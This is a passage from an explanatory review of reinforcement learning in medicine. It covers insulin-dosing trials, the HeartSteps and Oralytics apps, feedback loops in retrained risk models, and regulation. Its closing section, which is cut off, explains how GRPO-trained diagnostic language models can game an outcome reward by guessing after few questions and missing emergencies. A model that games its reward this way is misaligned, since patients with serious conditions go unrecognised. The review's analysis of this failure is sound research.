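| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severely low glucose, or high glucose with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. But if a serious event affected one patient in 20, there would still be a 44% chance that no patient in a trial of this size would have one.

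The trial had no control group, and glucose would probably have fallen anyway, because the patients were in hospital to get it under control, with standard meals and close monitoring. When Wang and colleagues calculated the sample size, they assumed that treatment by clinicians would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L, from about 11 mmol/L. It fell by the same amount with RL-DITR. The trial therefore supports the feasibility of supervised use, but gives no reason to think that RL did better than the doctors would have.

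### Larger trials without reinforcement learning

The same hospital group ran a larger, randomised trial at about the same time. In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 149 patients at three Shanghai hospitals to insulin doses either suggested by a system called iNCDSS or chosen by senior specialists. They describe iNCDSS as based on AI and machine learning but don't call it RL, and they cite a different development study from the one on RL-DITR, so their results can't count as a test of RL-DITR.

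Over five days, glucose was in the target range 76.4% of the time with iNCDSS and 73.6% with the specialists. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval –2.7 to 8.0). Ying and colleagues had decided in advance to count the system as no worse if the interval excluded a deficit of 6 points, which it did. A trial would need about 600 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a true advantage of 2.7 points. Because doctors accepted 98.9% of the suggestions, the results are fairly direct evidence about the system's own doses, at least for patients like these on specialist wards.

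*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the seven randomised trials found in a search up to July 2026, including the one by Ying and colleagues. Its descriptions of the seven systems mention neural networks, comparison with similar past cases and fixed dosing rules, but not RL. Most of the trials were small and short, and one had only six participants.

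One of the seven tested a form of imitation learning, using a neural network trained to copy an existing insulin controller from about 4.5 million simulated days of its decisions. During 20-hour hotel stays, people with type 1 diabetes had glucose in range 86.1% of the time with the network and 87.3% with the original controller. Simulated training carried over well to patients here, but the network only had to copy a proven controller, not discover a better policy.

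In one study, patients with type 2 diabetes told a voice assistant their morning glucose at home, and it adjusted their daily insulin using dosing rules approved by clinicians. After eight weeks, 81.3% had reached their glucose target, compared with 25.0% under standard care. The assistant changed each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, while patients under standard care had 1.6 changes. A trial that compares an RL system with standard care could find a similar benefit just because the system adjusts doses more often. To show that the learned policy helps, the trial would need a control group whose doses are adjusted equally often using a simple set of rules.

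## Health apps that learn while they treat

No hospital would let a computer try out insulin doses at random, but a phone app that reminds people to take a walk can experiment much more freely because a badly timed reminder does little harm. Researchers have therefore been able to use health apps to test online RL on real participants, with a system that keeps learning from the people it treats.

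HeartSteps, which suggests short walks, and Oralytics, which prompts people to brush their teeth, both have detailed published records. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes the algorithm for a HeartSteps trial in people with mildly raised blood pressure, and *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyses what it learned. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Oralytics algorithm and analyses what it learned. The three teams share members and include the apps' designers.

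| | HeartSteps | Oralytics |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 91 adults with stage 1 hypertension | 79 dental patients, 72 with usable data |
| Decisions per person | 5 a day, or 450 in the 90 days analysed | 2 a day, or 140 in 70 days |
| Action | send a walking suggestion or not | send a brushing prompt or not |
| Reward | logarithm of the steps in the next 30 minutes | brushing quality in seconds, adjusted for the likely effect of prompts on later brushing |
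| Whose data shape the policy | the user's own | all participants' |
| Updates | every night | every Sunday |

### Few decisions and a lot of noise

Atari 100k, the benchmark for learning games from little data, allows 100,000 actions, while Oralytics had 140 per person. Data from people is also noisier than data from games. A Fitbit counts some hand movements as steps, and a phone can't detect that its owner is stuck in a meeting.

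Suppose a suggestion raises the log of the half-hour step count by 0.2 (about 22% more steps), and the log count has a standard deviation of 2. The app would need 800 half-hours with a suggestion and 800 without before the difference was twice its standard error. At five decisions a day, that takes 320 days.

A longer trial might not help, because people tire of messages. Liao and colleagues report that in an earlier HeartSteps trial, the suggestions had less effect the longer people had been in the study. After frequent messages, people also responded less and tended to walk less later. A reward that covers only the next half-hour includes the benefit of a message but not these later declines, so a learner that maximises it will tend to send too many messages.

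Asking users questions can tire them too. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) tested an algorithm that learns when to ask, in simulations based on 42 HeartSteps participants. When questions slightly reduced later rewards, the algorithm did worse at first than one that never asked, but its rewards later grew faster.

### Thompson sampling step by step

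Both apps use versions of Thompson sampling. In this simplified example, the walking app has to learn a single number, the average gain in log steps from a suggestion.

1. The app starts with a belief about the gain, in the form of a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4.
2. It calculates how much of the curve lies above zero. The answer is 69%, which is the current probability that suggestions help.
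3. It sends a suggestion with a probability of 69%.
4. It records the steps in the next half-hour.
5. At night it updates the curve with the day's results, and the next day it starts again from step 2.

Suppose that after four days the app has sent ten suggestions and withheld ten, and log steps averaged 0.6 *lower* after a suggestion. With a standard deviation of 2 for single results, this difference has a variance of 2²/10 + 2²/10 = 0.8, while the starting belief has a variance of 0.4² = 0.16. The update weights each by one over its variance, which gives 1.25 for the data and 6.25 for the belief:

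new mean = (6.25 × 0.2 + 1.25 × (−0.6)) / (6.25 + 1.25) = 0.07

The new standard deviation is 1/√7.5 = 0.37, and 57% of the curve now lies above zero, so four discouraging days have lowered the probability of a suggestion from 69% to 57%. A greedy learner without a starting belief would have stopped sending suggestions and become stuck, like the learner that stopped choosing treatment B. If the difference is still −0.6 after a hundred half-hours of each kind, the mean drops to −0.33 and the probability to 7%.

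The real algorithms let the gain depend on the situation. HeartSteps uses four features: recent messages, app use, location, and how much the person's walking at that time of day has varied over the past week. The belief then covers several numbers, but the steps are the same.

### Getting past the slow start

Liao and colleagues took the starting belief from the earlier HeartSteps trial, in which 37 healthy but inactive adults used the app for 42 days and received each suggestion with a fixed probability of 30%. For features with a statistically clear effect, they used the estimated effect as the starting mean and the spread between people as the standard deviation. For the others, they set the mean to zero and halved the standard deviation, so a feature would have little influence unless a new user's data showed a strong pattern.

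This saves time only if the earlier participants resemble the new ones. In the numerical example, the starting belief has as much weight as 50 half-hours with a suggestion and 50 without, which is 20 days of data. If the new users like the suggestions less than the earlier participants did, the app could send too many for weeks.

Oralytics started with less data. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) describes an earlier study that recorded 32 people's brushing for 28 days without sending them messages. Because those records couldn't show how people respond to messages, the designers also relied on experts.

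Both apps use linear models with a handful of features. A simple model will miss some real patterns, but it needs less data and is less likely to pick up false ones. HeartSteps also keeps errors in predicting how much someone would have walked anyway from distorting its estimate of a suggestion's effect. If the app had a 60% chance of sending a suggestion, the model codes a suggestion as +0.4 and its absence as −0.6. Values coded this way average zero whatever the probability of sending, so a bad forecast of ordinary walking isn't mistaken for an effect of the message. This works because the exact probability of each of the app's decisions is known, whereas researchers using hospital records have to estimate the probabilities of doctors' decisions.

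Before the new trial, Liao and colleagues tuned and tested the algorithm on 37 simulated participants based on the earlier trial. It earned more reward than standard Thompson sampling for 29 of them. This was a fairly easy test, since the simulated participants responded according to the same kind of linear equation that the algorithm uses.

### Keeping both options open

Thompson sampling can still almost stop choosing an action, as the 7% in the example shows. HeartSteps therefore keeps the probability of a suggestion between fixed bounds. The 2019 design set them at 10% and 80%, while Ghosh and colleagues report 20% and 80% for the trial. A 20% floor would replace the 7% in the example, giving an average of one suggestion a day. If the user begins to respond, perhaps because the weather improves, the app will have data that show the change.

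The drawback is that some people keep getting messages that don't work for them. In the pilot phase, one participant showed no sign of responding, but the probability of sending a message stayed between 20% and 40%. Liao and colleagues thought this was likely too much for a three-month study.

The algorithm also charges each message for the fatigue it may cause. It keeps a running "dosage" of recent messages, which it updates at every decision time:

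new dosage = 0.95 × old dosage + 1 if the user has received a message since the last decision

The dosage approaches 20 for someone who gets a message every time and averages about 4 for someone who gets one a fifth of the time. If the messages stop, the dosage halves in just under three days. The algorithm uses the dosage to estimate how much another message would reduce later rewards, and the gain from sending it must exceed that reduction rather than just exceed zero. In the numerical example, a reduction of 0.1 would lower the probability of sending a message on the first day from 69% to 60%.

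The charge adjusted slowly in the pilot. One participant who had responded strongly began to lose interest around 10 July, but the probability of a suggestion did not start to fall noticeably until 16 July. Liao and colleagues concluded that the method needed improvement.

Oralytics lowers the reward for a prompt to account for the fatigue it may cause later. It also varies the probability of a prompt smoothly with the estimated benefit, so that small chance variations in the data can't change the policy abruptly and a repeat of the trial is more likely to produce similar results. *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions* (2024) found that a smooth rule of this kind produced about as much reward as ε-greedy in simulations of Oralytics.

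### When the software fails

Researchers register a clinical trial's treatment in advance, and in these trials the learning algorithm is part of the treatment. If engineers improvised repairs halfway through, nobody could say exactly what the trial had tested. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) describes how the Oralytics team planned an automatic monitoring system instead, after a pilot with ten people. When the system detects a fault, it applies one of three rules:

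- If a phone can't fetch the latest schedule of prompts, it follows the last one it received. Each morning's schedule covers 70 days, so the phone doesn't run out.
- If the server can't make a schedule, it sends each prompt with a probability of 50%.
- If data are missing or garbled, the system stores them but doesn't learn from them.

The trial needed all three safeguards. The RL service went down for two days in November 2023, affecting 23 participants, and for two days in January 2024, affecting 24. The 50% rule keeps data from such periods useful. If the server had sent nothing during a fault, researchers would have had no prompted sessions to compare with the others. The safeguards didn't catch an engineering fault that saved seven participants' data incorrectly, and Trella and colleagues had to leave them out.

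### Did the apps learn anything?

Suppose the algorithm predicts for three months that suggestions will help a certain user. She may really respond to them, or the algorithm may have drawn a false conclusion from a few good days. Ghosh and colleagues devised a test that can distinguish these cases. They fit a model to each user's data, set the effect of suggestions in the model to zero, and run the algorithm on this simulated user with new random draws. They repeat this 500 times to see how often the same pattern appears when suggestions have no effect. The test requires rerunning whatever made the treatment decisions, so it can't be used on hospital records of decisions made by doctors.

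Of the 63 HeartSteps users with enough data, 17 had forecasts that favoured suggestions at least 90% of the time. None of the 500 simulated trials had that many, which is good evidence that the algorithm had learned something about at least some of these users. It also appears to have learned that suggestions work better when a person's walking at that time of day has been steady. The designers had also expected app use to matter, but the test did not support this.

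The result depends on which pattern researchers look for. When Ghosh and colleagues counted users with consistently positive *or* consistently negative forecasts, they found 18, and about 20% of the simulated trials had a more extreme count. They describe the method as exploratory.

Trella and colleagues applied the test to 16 situations in Oralytics. Prompts seemed to help in the evening when people had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. They seemed not to help in the morning when people already brushed almost ideally and had received more prompts. The algorithm's forecasts also rose for poor brushers in the morning, but they rose the same way in simulations where prompts had no benefit, so the rise may not reflect learning.

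An algorithm can learn a real pattern without helping its users much. In the HeartSteps pilot, seven of eight participants walked more after decision times than in the week before they had the app, and the average gain was 125 steps per half-hour. The pilot had no control group, so the gain could reflect the novelty of the app or its other features. Trella and colleagues leave it to a separate analysis to determine whether prompts improved brushing.

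*A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* provides better evidence, from a randomised trial of a different walking app with 7,711 people in its analysis. In the first month, average daily steps rose by 676 in the RL group, 467 in a group with random messages, 440 in a group with a fixed rule and 390 in the control group. The random group is the most useful comparison because it shows what messages achieve without learning. The RL group's increase exceeded the random group's by 209 steps a day in the first month and 137 in the second, or 3.7% and 2.4% of what people walked before the trial. Learning therefore appears to have had a real but small benefit, which shrank in the second month.

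### One policy each or one for everybody

HeartSteps learns separately for each user, while Oralytics pools everyone's data into one policy. In an invented example, a prompt adds 5 seconds of brushing on average, its true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, and brushing time varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. After 140 decisions, half of them with a prompt, an estimate from one person's data has a standard error of 10 seconds. Pooling data from 72 people reduces the standard error of the average effect to 1.2 seconds, but each person's true effect differs from that average by about 5 seconds. The pooled estimate is therefore about twice as accurate for an individual. Matching that accuracy with one person's data would take about 288 days.

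Gazi and colleagues describe partial pooling as a compromise. In this example, the best mix gives about 20% of the weight to a person's own data and 80% to the group's, which reduces the typical error to 4.5 seconds. The person's own data get more weight as more data are collected. But pooling complicates later analysis, because one participant's results affect how the app treats the others.

Trella and colleagues compared full pooling with no pooling in simulations based on the Oralytics trial. Average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 without. The difference is statistically clear but too small to matter for dental health, and they detected no difference at the 25th percentile. They concluded that pooling was worthwhile, but a more cautious reading is that the choice hardly matters in a 70-day trial.

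### Learning from one trial to the next

An algorithm can adjust to its users during a trial, but only within its original design. Oralytics participants reported their usual brushing times at the start, and *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) notes that the prompt times then stayed fixed. If someone brushed earlier than usual, a prompt could arrive too late to help. The algorithm could learn whether to send a prompt but could not change its timing. *SigmaScheduling* (2025) used the brushing times of 68 participants to test another way to schedule these decisions, which designers could adopt in a later version.

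HeartSteps has gone through several such rounds. Gazi and colleagues count four deployments, with inactive adults, people with stage 1 hypertension (twice) and people with obesity. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes preparations for another. In a trial with cardiac rehabilitation patients, twice a day the app has a fixed 50% chance of sending an activity suggestion. The researchers use the data to build a simulator and set the starting beliefs for the next RL algorithm.

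Mistakes can also pass from one trial to the next. If the same old data are used to set the starting beliefs and build the simulator, a false pattern in those data will look right in both. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) proposes updating the simulator after each deployment, which can expose an error because the new data come from new people and randomised messages.

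For apps like these, learning between trials probably matters more than learning within a trial, since each person supplies so little data and designers can change the features, timing and messages only between trials. Learning within a trial is still useful when new users differ from earlier ones. Researchers could measure its value by comparing an algorithm that keeps learning with a fixed policy from the previous trial. The next Oralytics trial won't make this comparison. According to Tundra Space's copy of the registry entry, *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, researchers plan to enrol 230 people between January 2026 and September 2027. The control group gets no coaching, so even a clear benefit wouldn't show that RL works better than ordinary reminders.

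### Why this doesn't carry over to emergencies

With a floor of 20% in intensive care, a system would withhold a vasopressor from one in five patients in septic shock even when it was almost certain that they needed the drug. If the server failed, the drug would be given or withheld at random with equal probability. Some patients would die before the first weekly update, and a reward for survival would come too late to guide the next dose. An hour without blood pressure support can do permanent damage, whereas an app can make up for a bad prompt the next day.

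Randomising treatment in hospitals is easier to defend when doctors have no good reason to prefer either option. HeartSteps applies a similar principle. If the phone's sensors suggest that the user is driving, the app sends nothing instead of randomising.

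## Clinical models retrained on records they have changed

Most of the evidence on this problem concerns risk-prediction models, which estimate a patient's chance of dying or of some other event. These models are not trained with RL and do not choose treatments, but staff act on their predictions, the results go into the patients' charts, and developers later retrain the models on those charts. An RL policy has the same problem if its developers retrain it on records of care that it influenced.

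### An alert that works until retraining

Suppose 1,000 patients a year show a certain warning sign, and 200 of them would deteriorate with ordinary care. A model learns from old charts that the sign means a 20% risk, and it alerts staff whenever the risk is at least 10%. Staff respond with a treatment that prevents 150 of the 200 cases.

The new charts show 50 cases among 1,000 patients, a risk of 5%. A model retrained on that year alone stops sending alerts, so staff go back to ordinary care and the number of cases rises back to 200.

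The retrained model describes its records correctly. Patients with the sign had a 5% risk because staff received alerts and treated the patients. But the hospital needs to know what the risk would be without an alert in order to decide whether to send one.

This error eventually corrects itself, because the returning cases raise the recorded risk again. If the hospital retrains every year on the previous year's charts, the alert works every other year, and an average of 125 patients a year deteriorate instead of 50. If it pools the charts from all years, the alert lasts three years before it first disappears, and after that it is missing one year in three.

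Ordinary care can distort medical records in the same way even before a hospital uses a model. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model that learned to predict a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated those patients more intensively.

An RL policy has one advantage here because it can attribute the low risk to the treatment. But if every patient with the sign was treated, a policy trained only on the new charts would have to extrapolate what happens to such patients without treatment, like the offline learners that had no record of a high dose.

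### Forecasts of death that cause deaths

Suppose a model predicts death for 100 patients, of whom 60 would die despite full treatment and 40 would live. Doctors believe the forecast and switch all 100 to palliative care, and all 100 die. The 40 wrong predictions look right in the records, and a model retrained on them will rate such patients as even more likely to die. Unlike the missing alert, this mistake produces no new cases that could correct it.

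Adam and colleagues simulated this loop with the records of 31,269 intensive care patients, about 10% of whom had died. They trained a model to predict death and set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 20% of survivors. They then went through later patients in batches. Whenever the model flagged someone who had survived, they changed the record to a death, as if doctors had given up on treatment. After each batch, they retrained the model on the altered records and reset the threshold. They tested the model on unaltered records.

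The model wrongly flagged more and more survivors in the test set, but its AUC (area under the curve), a standard measure of accuracy, stayed about the same. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the loop pushed more survivors over the threshold without changing the ranking much.

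Retraining helped when the predictions did not affect the records. When they did, a model trained on the first two years of data and never updated did better than one retrained regularly.

Retraining on only the latest year's records was one of the worst methods, although earlier researchers had recommended it because it adapts fastest when a hospital changes its record system. Keeping the original, unaffected records in the training data slowed the rise in false alarms.

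So did doctors who followed the model only part of the time. Adam and colleagues also tried making the simulated doctors trust the model less as its false alarms on the original training records increased. This worked for one type of model but not for another, whose alarm threshold kept rising. The higher threshold reduced false alarms on the old records, so the doctors trusted the model more while it got worse on new patients.

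Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case. Of 1,000 patients, 900 would normally survive, and the model would wrongly flag 180 of them. If all 180 then died, deaths would rise from 100 to 280 in one round, which any hospital would notice. If the model raised fewer false alarms and doctors were more sceptical of it, the loop would be weaker but much harder to detect.

### Successful predictions can also spoil the records

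Vaid and colleagues used 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate models whose predictions help patients. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports the results, partly as losses of *specificity*, the share of patients without the event whom a model does not flag.

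| Simulated use | Effect |
|---|---|
| Staff use a mortality model, and developers retrain it once | The model loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| Staff use a kidney injury model, and developers then train a new mortality model | The mortality model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| Staff use both models at the same time | Each model lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

A 39% relative loss would lower a model's specificity from 80% to 49%. The model would then wrongly flag about half of the patients without the event, instead of a fifth.

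In the second simulation, the developers of the mortality model could have problems even if they had never deployed a model themselves. Preventing kidney injuries also prevents some of the deaths that would follow, so the charts no longer show the usual link between early symptoms and death. When staff use both models at once, a treatment prompted by one prediction can make the other out of date. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends basing predictions on newly collected data in that situation, but acknowledges that this can be costly or impractical.

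These models produced more false alarms, while the 1,000-patient alert stopped firing. The difference may come from how the hospital sets the threshold. If it stays at 10%, alerts stop once the recorded risk falls below that. If staff lower the threshold to keep catching the same share of the remaining cases, they must flag many more patients, because the warning signs now predict deterioration less well.

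### Better accuracy, worse care

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can harm patients without any retraining, and that its accuracy can improve as it does so. In the paper's example, a cancer centre wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects, so it treats only the patients who a model predicts will live longest, based on how fast their tumours grow. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though they benefit most from radiotherapy because their tumours respond better to it.

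With invented numbers, and 100 patients in each group, the result might look like this:

| Tumour | Alive after six months when all got radiotherapy | Alive after six months under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing, still treated | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing, no longer treated | 40 | 20 |

The new rule causes 20 additional deaths within six months. Even so, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. Doctors already use some forecasts in a similar way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid overtreating patients with a poor prognosis, on the assumption that more treatment would be futile.

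Whether a higher AUC is good news depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked this out for a model that uses one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one:

| Patients treated under the new rule | Patients treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at highest risk | none | harm | benefit |
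| Those at highest risk | all | benefit | harm |
| Those with the best outlook | none | benefit | harm |
| Those with the best outlook | all | harm | benefit |

The 1,000-patient alert fits the first row, where a falling AUC is a sign that the treatment works. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might respond to the fall by withdrawing an alert that was saving lives. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful rules whose AUC rose even when the treatment's effect differed little between the groups. Their proofs do not cover the usual situation, in which the hospital previously treated some patients and not others.

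*Calibration*, another common measure, can mislead too. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs, so that 20% of the patients given a 20% risk have the event. Under the same assumptions, van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to patients' outcomes. For example, if 20% of patients with the warning sign deteriorated both before and after the alerts began, the alerts would not have changed their outcomes.

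According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, the Epic Sepsis Model, deployed in hundreds of US hospitals, had an AUC of 0.63 at a large academic centre. It missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and sent alerts in 18% of hospital stays. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results like these may come from a bad model or from a useful one that changed its patients' outcomes.

Suppose 1,000 patients are heading for an illness, a model flags 600 of them, and staff prevent 400 of those cases. The model flagged only 200 of the 600 cases that remain, so it seems to have missed two-thirds. This effect is probably not the main explanation for sepsis, because an alert often speeds up treatment for a condition the patient already has. It would also require staff to have acted on the alerts. Still, the accuracy figures alone can't rule it out.

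### Why hospitals retrain anyway

Never updating a model avoids retraining loops, but the model can become less accurate as patients and medical practice change. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* replayed several years of emergency visits. A fixed model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while with weekly retraining it fell only from 0.851 to 0.838. Monthly retraining ranked patients about as well as weekly retraining.

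Retraining produced a smaller gain in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, where the average AUC over six years was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with an update every six months. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (Guan and Bates, 2025) describes a similar decline over time in models of cardiac surgery risk in the UK.

The two emergency department studies replayed past data, so their models did not influence the records they learned from. Such studies can measure the benefit of retraining but not the harm from a feedback loop. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, which covers several hospitals, also used past data and acknowledges that tests in real clinical settings would be more valuable.

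In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* described feedback loops as "not yet observed in healthcare". Later work by Adam, Vaid, van Amsterdam and their colleagues consists of simulations and proofs, so it can show how such loops could arise but not how often they occur in hospitals. Feedback loops probably matter less for admission forecasts than for alerts, because a forecast mostly affects bed planning, while an alert affects how staff treat the patient.

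### Finding out what happens without an alert

The first step is to record what the model predicted, whether staff saw the prediction and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues recommend this because most other remedies depend on it. Developers can then at least identify the patients whose care the model may have changed.

They could then leave those patients out of retraining. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every patient the model had flagged worked almost as well as knowing exactly which records were wrong. But this also removes most of the sickest patients. In the 1,000-patient example, it would remove everyone with the warning sign, so the retrained model would learn nothing new about that sign.

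Developers could instead look at patients whose alerts staff ignored. If 100 patients went untreated and 20 deteriorated, the risk without treatment would seem to be 20%. But staff may ignore alerts for patients who look well, which would confound the estimate.

Random selection avoids that bias, and the health apps similarly protect their data by keeping the chance of sending a message within fixed bounds. Suppose the hospital withholds the alert from a random 100 of the 1,000 patients. About 20 of them will deteriorate, giving an estimated risk of 20% (95% confidence interval roughly 12% to 28%). The whole interval is above the 10% threshold, so the hospital should keep the alert. Withholding it leads to about 15 extra cases a year, because those 100 patients face a risk of 20% instead of 5%.

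Adam and colleagues doubt that clinicians would accept random decisions, because clinicians may stop trusting a model that treats two similar patients differently. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives some caregivers access to the model and others none, so that each caregiver always works the same way.

*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* objects that a trial of a year or more may end after the model is out of date, or after a new guideline has changed the definition of the disease. A new guideline affects both groups in the trial, though, so the comparison can remain fair if researchers use one definition of the outcome throughout. The more serious worry is that the result may not apply to the next version of the model. Keeping a small randomly chosen group after the trial would help with that.

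Another option is to train the model to predict something else, such as the patient's risk without treatment or how much treatment would lower that risk. In the radiotherapy example, a model of treatment benefit would predict a gain of 20 percentage points for fast-growing tumours and none for slow-growing ones, so the centre would treat the right patients. However, such a model needs data on similar patients with and without treatment. If doctors' reasons for treating are missing from the charts, its estimates can be as wrong as those of the sepsis policies.

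An easier check is to run a frozen copy of the original model in the background and compare its predictions with those of each retrained version. In the example, the frozen copy still gives patients with the warning sign a 20% risk when the retrained model gives them 5%. The hospital should investigate a gap that large before the update goes live. But the gap could also mean that patients are healthier or that ordinary care has improved. If so, the frozen copy is out of date and the hospital should accept the update. The retrained model will fit the latest charts better in either case, so the hospital still needs some patients without alerts to tell which explanation is right.

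### The ethics of holding back an alert

If an alert works, withholding it harms patients. In the example, withholding alerts leads to 15 extra cases, even allowing for the ordinary care that staff would still give. A year in which the retrained model stops giving alerts leads to 150, but a hospital that understands the loop can avoid both harms by keeping the old alert for everyone. Withholding alerts is therefore hard to justify unless there is real doubt that the alert still helps.

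Doubt about a model is usually greatest when a hospital first introduces it. If the hospital can't train all its staff at once, it can choose at random which wards start first and compare their patients with those on the wards still waiting. Later, it could limit random withholding to patients near the alert threshold, for whom the benefit is least certain, and stop as soon as a clear difference appears. Withholding from 2% of patients instead of 10% would reduce the harm in the example to about three cases a year, but the estimate from a single year would be too imprecise to be much use.

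The balance of risks can be different for a forecast of death. Patients whose doctors don't see the forecast still receive ordinary care, while patients whose doctors do see it may lose treatment if it is wrong. Showing the forecast to every doctor without a trial may therefore be riskier than withholding it from some of them.

### Rules for systems that keep learning

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to monitor their high-risk AI systems after sale, partly to catch risks from systems that continue to learn. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn in use must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops that remain.

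This wording fits the self-fulfilling forecast of death better than the 1,000-patient alert, whose original predictions were correct. It may also be unclear whether it covers models that stay fixed between yearly updates. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that they will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

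In the United States, manufacturers generally need new FDA authorisation for changes that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how they can get planned changes authorised in advance, including updates that software makes automatically. A change control plan describes the changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, sets the results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. The guidance isn't binding, and FDA reissued it in August 2025. Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, notes that a change outside the plan, or one that fails the plan's tests, still needs a new submission.

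According to the 2024 text, test data should be independent of the training data and generally come from several other sites. This helps show whether a model works elsewhere, but it may not reveal a loop. If the other hospitals use the same alert, their charts will also show a 5% risk, and the retrained model will pass the test.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticised earlier FDA principles for focusing their discussion of monitoring mainly on predictive performance. A manufacturer can set a stricter test in its own plan. For the 1,000-patient alert, the plan could require evidence of a patient group's risk without treatment before any update stops alerts for that whole group.

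## Language models that question and advise patients

The questions a language model asks a patient affect what information it has when it gives advice. If it stops asking too soon, it may never get the answer that would have shown its first guess was wrong.

*PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common way to train such a model. The model first imitates example consultations, which is called supervised fine-tuning. It then practises on simulated patients, and RL makes the wording of its successful consultations more likely. The reward is usually an *outcome reward*, which depends only on whether the final diagnosis was correct. A *process reward* scores the steps along the way, for example by whether a question was useful.

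### Several attempts at one case

Many developers use an algorithm called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). It needs no value estimates. Instead, the model attempts the same case several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward R with those of the whole group:

advantage = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. This leaves the credit assignment problem from the Atari games unsolved. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) point out in *When to Ask, When to Answer* that a useful question and a redundant one in the same attempt get the same advantage.

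Suppose a patient has chest pain from a strained muscle and can safely go home. The right decision earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each question costs 0.03. The model makes four attempts:

| Questions asked | Decision | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | home (a lucky guess) | 0.97 | +0.69 |
| 4 | home | 0.88 | +0.51 |
| 4 | hospital (wrong) | −0.12 | −1.48 |
| 8 | home | 0.76 | +0.27 |

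Training reinforces the lucky guess most strongly. The third attempt may have asked the same four questions as the second and misread the answers, but training discourages the questions as well as the mistake.

Guessing can score higher on average than careful questioning if the guesses are usually right. Suppose a correct decision scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each question subtracts 0.03. If 95% of patients with chest pain can go home, a model that sends everyone home after one question averages 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92, even though it misses every emergency. A model that asks four questions and is always right averages 0.88. If the designer scores a missed emergency as −1 instead of 0, the first model's average falls to 0.87, slightly below the second's.

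Once a model has learned the shortcut, emergencies may not correct it. Suppose it attempts the same emergency case four times and sends the patient home each time, after one, two, three and four questions. The rewards differ only in the penalty for asking questions, so the attempt with one question gets an advantage of +1.16, and the model learns to ask even fewer. An attempt that discovered the emergency would reverse this, but such attempts become rarer as the model asks fewer questions.

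### Higher scores from fewer questions

In the preprint *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) looked for such shortcuts in three simulated tasks: reviewing a request for a repeat prescription, assessing chest or abdominal pain, and choosing how strongly to treat a patient with anticoagulants. They trained MedGemma, a medical model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO with eight attempts per case. A simulator told the model whether each finding it asked about was present, and each question carried a penalty of 0.03.

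Murphy and Saenz wrote the simulator's rules, so they could calculate the best next question at every point and the score an ideal interviewer would get. They also chose the scores for right and wrong decisions, and no clinical experts have validated those scores.

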